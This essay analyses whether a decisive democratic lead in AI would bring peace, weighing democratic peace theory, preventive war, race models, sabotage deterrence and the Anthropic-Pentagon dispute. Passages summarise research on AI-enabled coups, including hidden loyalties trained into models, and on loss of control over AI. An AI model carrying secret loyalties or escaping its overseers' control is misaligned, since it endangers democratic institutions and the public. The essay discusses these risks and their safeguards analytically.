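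Democracies' success could also weaken the bond between them. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) argue that democracies stick together partly because autocracies threaten them all, so their own differences matter more as that threat fades. But Dafoe, Oneal and Russett, in *The Democratic Peace*, reanalysed the data with corrected tests and found that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the share of democracies grew after 1816. That favours Amodei's hope, though the data include no case of a democracy with a decisive lead in AI over its allies.

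### What the four cases rest on

The table below labels a claim "stated" if the authors make it, and "inferred" if they don't but their case seems to need it or point towards it.

| Possible support | NSCAI (2021) | Altman (2024) | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Amodei (2024–26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies do not fight one another | Absent | Absent | Absent | Inferred from his hope that democracy will spread |
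| Democracies are more peaceful towards everyone | Absent | Inferred: only autocracies appear as attackers | Inferred from the record of dictators | Inferred: autocracies appear as the likely conquerors |
| Preponderance keeps the peace | Inferred from the stress on American predominance | Inferred from the call for an American-led coalition | Stated | Stated in part: rivals give up when they face a stronger enemy |
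| Democratic promises are more trustworthy | Inferred: Russian and Chinese promises are probably empty | Absent | Inferred: his deal needs an American guarantee | Inferred: others must trust the coalition to share |
| Fear of lock-in | Absent: the concern is repression, not permanent rule | Stated in a weaker form: AI entrenches autocrats | Stated | Stated |

Amodei comes closest to relying on the dyadic finding. If AI came to "structurally favor democracy everywhere", as he hopes, there would be more pairs of democracies and probably fewer wars, but he does not draw that conclusion. Dafoe, whom Amodei thanks for reviewing drafts of his 2024 essay, almost certainly knew of the democratic peace.

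The monadic claim, that democracies are more peaceful towards all states, matters more to the case for a decisive lead, because a dominant democracy would have to deal with many weaker non-democracies. Aschenbrenner concedes in Situational Awareness that China's Communist Party might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence, but adds that "the history of dictators of their ilk is not pretty". This is a reason to fear dictators, but it doesn't show how a democracy would behave with the same power. Current Affairs criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points out that the United States had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission.

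A decisive lead might also remove some of the reasons for democratic caution. In Kant's account, citizens hesitate to go to war because they would bear its burdens, and Slantchev and colleagues describe leaders who avoid wars they might lose. A government with robotic forces and near-certain victory would have much less reason to fear those burdens or defeat. Any restraint democracies have shown in the past is therefore an uncertain guide to how they would use such a lead.

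### Peace through preponderance

Aschenbrenner attributes peace to American "economic and military preeminence". The idea that one dominant state or alliance keeps the peace has a long history in international relations, and it does not require the strongest state to be a democracy. Rosato explains the democratic peace in a similar way, so some of the evidence against Rosato's explanation also counts against Aschenbrenner's.

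Slantchev and colleagues report a test by Gartzke, who added joint membership of NATO to standard statistical models of war. Joint membership had no significant effect, and including it did not change the effect of democracy. They also point out that Austria and Switzerland have stayed at peace without belonging to NATO, while Greece and Turkey have clashed even though both are members. But American power reaches beyond NATO's members, so the test weakens the explanation without refuting it.

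William Wohlforth made the best-known case for preponderance in 1999. He argued that the United States was so far ahead in every important kind of power that no other state could challenge it, which removed the usual contest for first place. The other major powers also had less reason to compete with one another for security, because none could risk making an enemy of the United States. A state that tried to catch up would alarm its neighbours long before it threatened the United States, which lay across an ocean.

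Nuno Monteiro replied in 2011 that the record since the Cold War was far from peaceful. The United States had been at war in 13 of the previous 22 years, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. These two decades made up less than a tenth of the country's history but more than a quarter of its time at war. He argued that this happened because no other great power can protect weaker states that resist the dominant one. Those states therefore have reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the dominant power has reason to stop them by force.

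Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, because Wohlforth was mainly concerned with the great powers and Monteiro counted wars against much weaker states. Together they suggest that a country with a decisive lead in AI would face little danger from a major rival but might often fight smaller countries, particularly if AI made those wars cheap. The commission, Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei mainly fear China, so they might accept that trade-off, but the smaller countries that were attacked would be less likely to consider the result stable.

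Wohlforth also expected American dominance to last for decades. Hugh White, an Australian strategist, says in *Hugh White on why Trump is abandoning US hegemony* that America's position after the Cold War was almost unprecedented and did not last. Kotkin (2026), in *Strategic Costs of US Global Success*, thinks the United States still holds a dominant share of the world's wealth and military power, but that its success has had destabilising side effects, because commerce and technology have spread so widely that rivals can exploit them. Amodei's "eternal 1991" requires dominance to last, which White doubts, and to bring stability, which Kotkin doubts. Amodei could answer that self-improving AI would make the next lead harder to overtake, but this is a forecast, and the years after 1991 offer no evidence for it.

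### Promises and permanent rule

Aschenbrenner's deal would work only if China trusted America's promises, and democracies might find it easier to earn that trust. G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that weaker states can watch and influence decisions in an open political system, and that a leading state can reassure them by binding itself through international institutions. Kenneth Schultz's work, which Slantchev and colleagues use as their main example, shows how open politics can also make a government's threats more credible. An opposition party has a strong reason to expose a bluff, so foreign governments can take a threat more seriously when the opposition backs it.

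But the ability to make credible threats doesn't make a state's promises reliable. An elected government can repudiate its predecessor's agreements, as the United States did in 2018 when it left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO's bombing helped to overthrow its ruler. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, find that democracies are no more reliable as allies than other states once they take into account how those states developed. Promises to allies are also easier to keep than promises to a defeated rival, because a state still needs its allies. China's leaders would therefore have good reason to ask for more than an American promise.

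The fear of lock-in doesn't depend on any claim about war. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would still regard it as a catastrophe if China used superintelligence to make the Communist Party's rule permanent but never attacked anyone. Their case would therefore hold even if someone refuted the democratic peace theory, but it would be much weaker if democracies with the same technology proved just as likely to make their own rulers permanent.

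## Objections: the danger of racing, the value of a lead, and abuse of power by democracies

### Does seeking a lead make war more likely?

If China's leaders didn't trust an American promise, they could also attack while they still had a chance of winning. An attack made to stop a rival from becoming stronger is called a preventive war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why such wars can happen even when a peaceful deal would leave both sides better off.

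Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would settle the dispute permanently, and the war would cost each of them the equivalent of 10 a year. Fighting is then worth 40 a year to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. But suppose one of them will have superintelligence next year and will then be certain to win. It can offer its rival the whole 100 this year, but nothing will stop it from taking everything afterwards. Over ten years the rival would get 100 by accepting and 400 by fighting now, so it has reason to fight even if neither government is aggressive or misinformed.

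A decisive lead would be this kind of shift. The more convincing Aschenbrenner's forecast is, the more reason Beijing has to act before it comes true. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to strike first.

Even a country that wants a lead only for its own protection faces a security dilemma, in which the steps it takes to defend itself look threatening to other states, which respond in kind. Chip bans and drone factories look much the same to Beijing whether Washington plans to defend Taiwan or to overthrow the Communist Party. Reassurance can help when neither side wants to attack, but it would help less with Amodei's version of the strategy, because he wants to weaken autocracies from within.

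Fearon himself gives the best reply in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. He doubts that AI would shift power so far between nuclear-armed states. To disarm China, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. China could respond with decoys, keep missile submarines in an inland lake, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries.

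If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI does not risk losing everything, so it has much less reason to gamble on war. But a lead would also be worth much less than Aschenbrenner and Amodei think. They can't easily use Fearon's argument to show that racing is less dangerous without giving up much of their reason to race.

Leaders may not share Fearon's view, however, and they will act on their own beliefs. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that the mere fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack, and recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He also sees reasons for China to hold back. It might prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs, then steal or copy them and put them to better use. It might also doubt that Washington could control AI built by a private company.

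Kreps thinks a faster race could be safer, because the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is. Brundage replies that rivalry already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness about progress, but governments that expect a decisive advantage have strong reasons to hide theirs.

### Alternatives: threatened sabotage and resilience

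In 2021, the commission chaired by Eric Schmidt wanted to preserve American predominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that an American project to monopolise superintelligence would invite attack. They still want the United States to compete, make its own chips and adopt AI weapons. But they expect rivals to hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, an arrangement they call "mutual assured AI malfunction".

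The sabotage could start with spying and secretly interfering with a model's training. If that failed, a state could openly hack the computers or power supply, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the defender would struggle to prevent this, since burying a data centre can make construction take three to five times as long. They want governments to make their thresholds clear, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, so that a dispute doesn't become a general war. The threat of sabotage would apply to a reckless democracy as much as to an autocracy.

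Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects is neither credible nor stable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and intelligence about it would probably be too poor to justify a war. He also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas this scheme relies on constant readiness to strike first.

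Mazarr would have both countries pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy has a similar purpose. They want a more resilient AI industry, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

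Resilience looks like the safer choice, because preparing to survive an attack alarms a rival less than preparing to launch one. It would protect the United States even without a decisive lead, but it could not stop a distant rival from pulling ahead. It also would not satisfy Amodei, who wants to limit repression inside autocracies as well.

### Does it matter who builds AI that nobody can control?

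All these plans assume that the state with the best AI would be able to use it. Max Tegmark rejects that assumption in *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 attack on the entente strategy. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the AI contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds AI that it can't control. He thinks the entente would make that outcome more likely, since China would respond by racing too and both sides would neglect safety.

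His case depends on his judgement that companies will learn to build AI that matches or exceeds human ability before they learn to control it. He argues that much of what they called alignment in 2024 trained models not to say bad things but did not change their goals. He also says that companies claiming to have a secret solution should publish it, because if they lost the race, they would want the winner to be able to control its AI too.

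Tegmark would allow controllable AI "tools" that meet national safety standards. More general systems would have to wait until their makers could offer numerical guarantees, much as a drug company must measure side effects before selling a drug. He expects China to adopt such rules in its own interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and then to join America in pressing other countries to follow.

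Tegmark's comparison with drugs is weaker than he suggests. A government gains little by letting its citizens take unsafe drugs, but it might gain a great deal by building superintelligence while its rivals wait. Tegmark can answer that uncontrollable AI offers no such gain, but rival governments would all have to believe him. Hendrycks and colleagues note that armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid, and that nobody can reliably verify a halt.

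Aschenbrenner and Amodei reply that whoever has a comfortable lead can slow down and make AI safe. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would necessarily have this effect. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites an influential model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In their model, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and greater safety slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Hostility also runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team would be just as happy for its rival to win, and at 1 it would consider that as bad as disaster. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level works out as:

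safety = lead ÷ hostility, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, its rival would have reason to overtake it by being reckless. Doubling the lead to 0.6 reduces the chance of disaster to 40%, but so does halving the hostility while keeping the lead at 0.3.

This supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei's claim that a lead can improve safety, but it also shows how that benefit could be lost. If a campaign to contain China doubled both the American lead and the hostility between the two countries, safety in the model wouldn't improve at all. The result also changes when teams don't know each other's abilities, and in some cases adding competitors then makes disaster less likely.

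Someone could accept much of Tegmark's argument and still choose to race. Suppose racing raised the chance of losing control of AI by 10 percentage points and lowered the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship by 20. Racing would be worth the risk only if the dictatorship were at least half as bad as losing control. These numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei is about what the real numbers are.

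Governments may also accept far more risk than they should. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10%.

### Would a lead be large and decisive?

Ding mainly objects that even very capable AI would take a long time to change the balance of power. Anthropic's staff wrote in May 2026 that a government could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which are used throughout the economy, and found that they spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, which attract less attention than new weapons.

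He also doubts the fear among Anthropic's staff that China would adopt AI faster than America. China has large cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate. Export controls look less attractive if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, because they would encourage China to build its own chip industry and it would have time to do so.

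Amodei would answer that AI, unlike electricity, can improve itself and do some of the work of putting itself to use. Ding admits that this might make AI different. But he points out that when OpenAI had three engineers build a product entirely with AI-written code, for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work. A ministry or an army would have far more to reorganise. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

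Self-improvement could therefore widen the gap between the best models much faster than the gap between armies. Hacking is the most worrying exception, because a government can use a new cyberweapon without first building a factory. Fearon concedes that one-sided superiority in hacking could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a while.

Estimates of the current gap between US and Chinese AI vary widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found that the performance gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. The gap seemed to close further after Kimi K3 appeared in July.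 In September, Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted the China specialist Samm Sacks calling it "narrow and fragile". In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

Hacking tests gave very different results. American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target system in 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from this one benchmark. Even so, the 44-point gap is large, and hacking is the area where a lead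 could matter soonest.

By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Percentages and months measure different things, and a small difference in average scores can hide a large one on the hardest tasks. CAISI's estimate of eight months also compares only publicly released models, so it excludes any that companies have kept private.

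America therefore appears to be ahead by nine months at most, and perhaps by very little. That is less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic's staff hoped for, or the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive. A lead that short would be enough only if AI began to improve itself very quickly, and even then the leader might have little time to spare for safety.

### Would the leading democracy stay restrained?

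Amodei no longer takes the good behaviour of democracies for granted. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among those who might use it to seize or abuse power, behind China's Communist Party but ahead of AI companies and other autocracies with large data centres. He fears that elected governments could have robotic soldiers that cannot refuse an order, as Aschenbrenner feared dictators would.

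Amodei would let democracies use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He wants an absolute ban on using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. Because democracies may need autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy to defend themselves, he would allow both, but only with great care. Existing law may not be enough to prevent such abuses. American officials could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could work out from the recordings who was disloyal. Amodei supports new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

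In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group might take over a democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with personally loyal AI systems. Someone at an AI company could train hidden loyalties into models that the government later used in its armed forces. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover. They propose safeguards such as training AI to obey the law, having outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

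A decisive lead would make such a coup much more dangerous. If a small group took over one of several equally strong countries, the others could resist, but nobody could resist a group that took over a country with a decisive lead. Fearon argues that if AI really offered godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

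In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how far to trust a democratic government with advanced AI. The Pentagon was using the company's Claude models and wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that the law already prohibited such surveillance and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use its products.

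In late February, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could let an adversary sabotage or spy on American systems. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said included protections on the same two subjects. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

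The government's conduct supports Amodei's fear, since it tried to punish a company for insisting on two of the limits he wants democracies to observe. But Anthropic could refuse publicly and challenge the government in court, whereas a Chinese company that defied the army could expect far less protection. The Pentagon also had a point about who should decide. Amodei lists AI companies among the threats, so he can hardly want their contracts to be the main protection against abuse. Legislation would be better, and it would also bind companies more willing to cooperate with the government.

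### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

An American government that abuses its power could still be much better than a Chinese one with the same lead. American voters can remove a president, and courts and newspapers can resist one. The comparison depends on how well those checks survive advanced AI and on what China would do with a lead.

Ding accepts that AI surveillance is a serious concern, but he thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression would become entrenched around the world if China kept pace in AI. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that the internet failed to liberate China, Russia and Iran, and that Chinese networks are just as unlikely to make free countries repressive. He also notes that the American company Perplexity has offered its users Chinese models, including a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship.

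This is a good answer to the claim that Chinese technology brings Chinese politics with it, but a weaker one for countries whose rulers already want to repress people, since better surveillance would help them do it. Ding is also discussing a China that has caught up with America. Aschenbrenner's worst case is a China so far ahead that it could impose its will, and we can learn little about that from the history of exported networks.

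Ding and Tegmark also distrust the companies' motives. Tegmark compares AI companies to tobacco and oil companies, which found creative arguments against regulation to protect their profits. Ding observes that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic now work there or hope to. But Nvidia, which has opposed the chip controls that Anthropic supports, also has a financial motive, since it would make money by selling the chips. Anthropic risked losing government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, which is hard to explain by profit alone, but that refusal is no evidence that its estimates of the Chinese threat are right.
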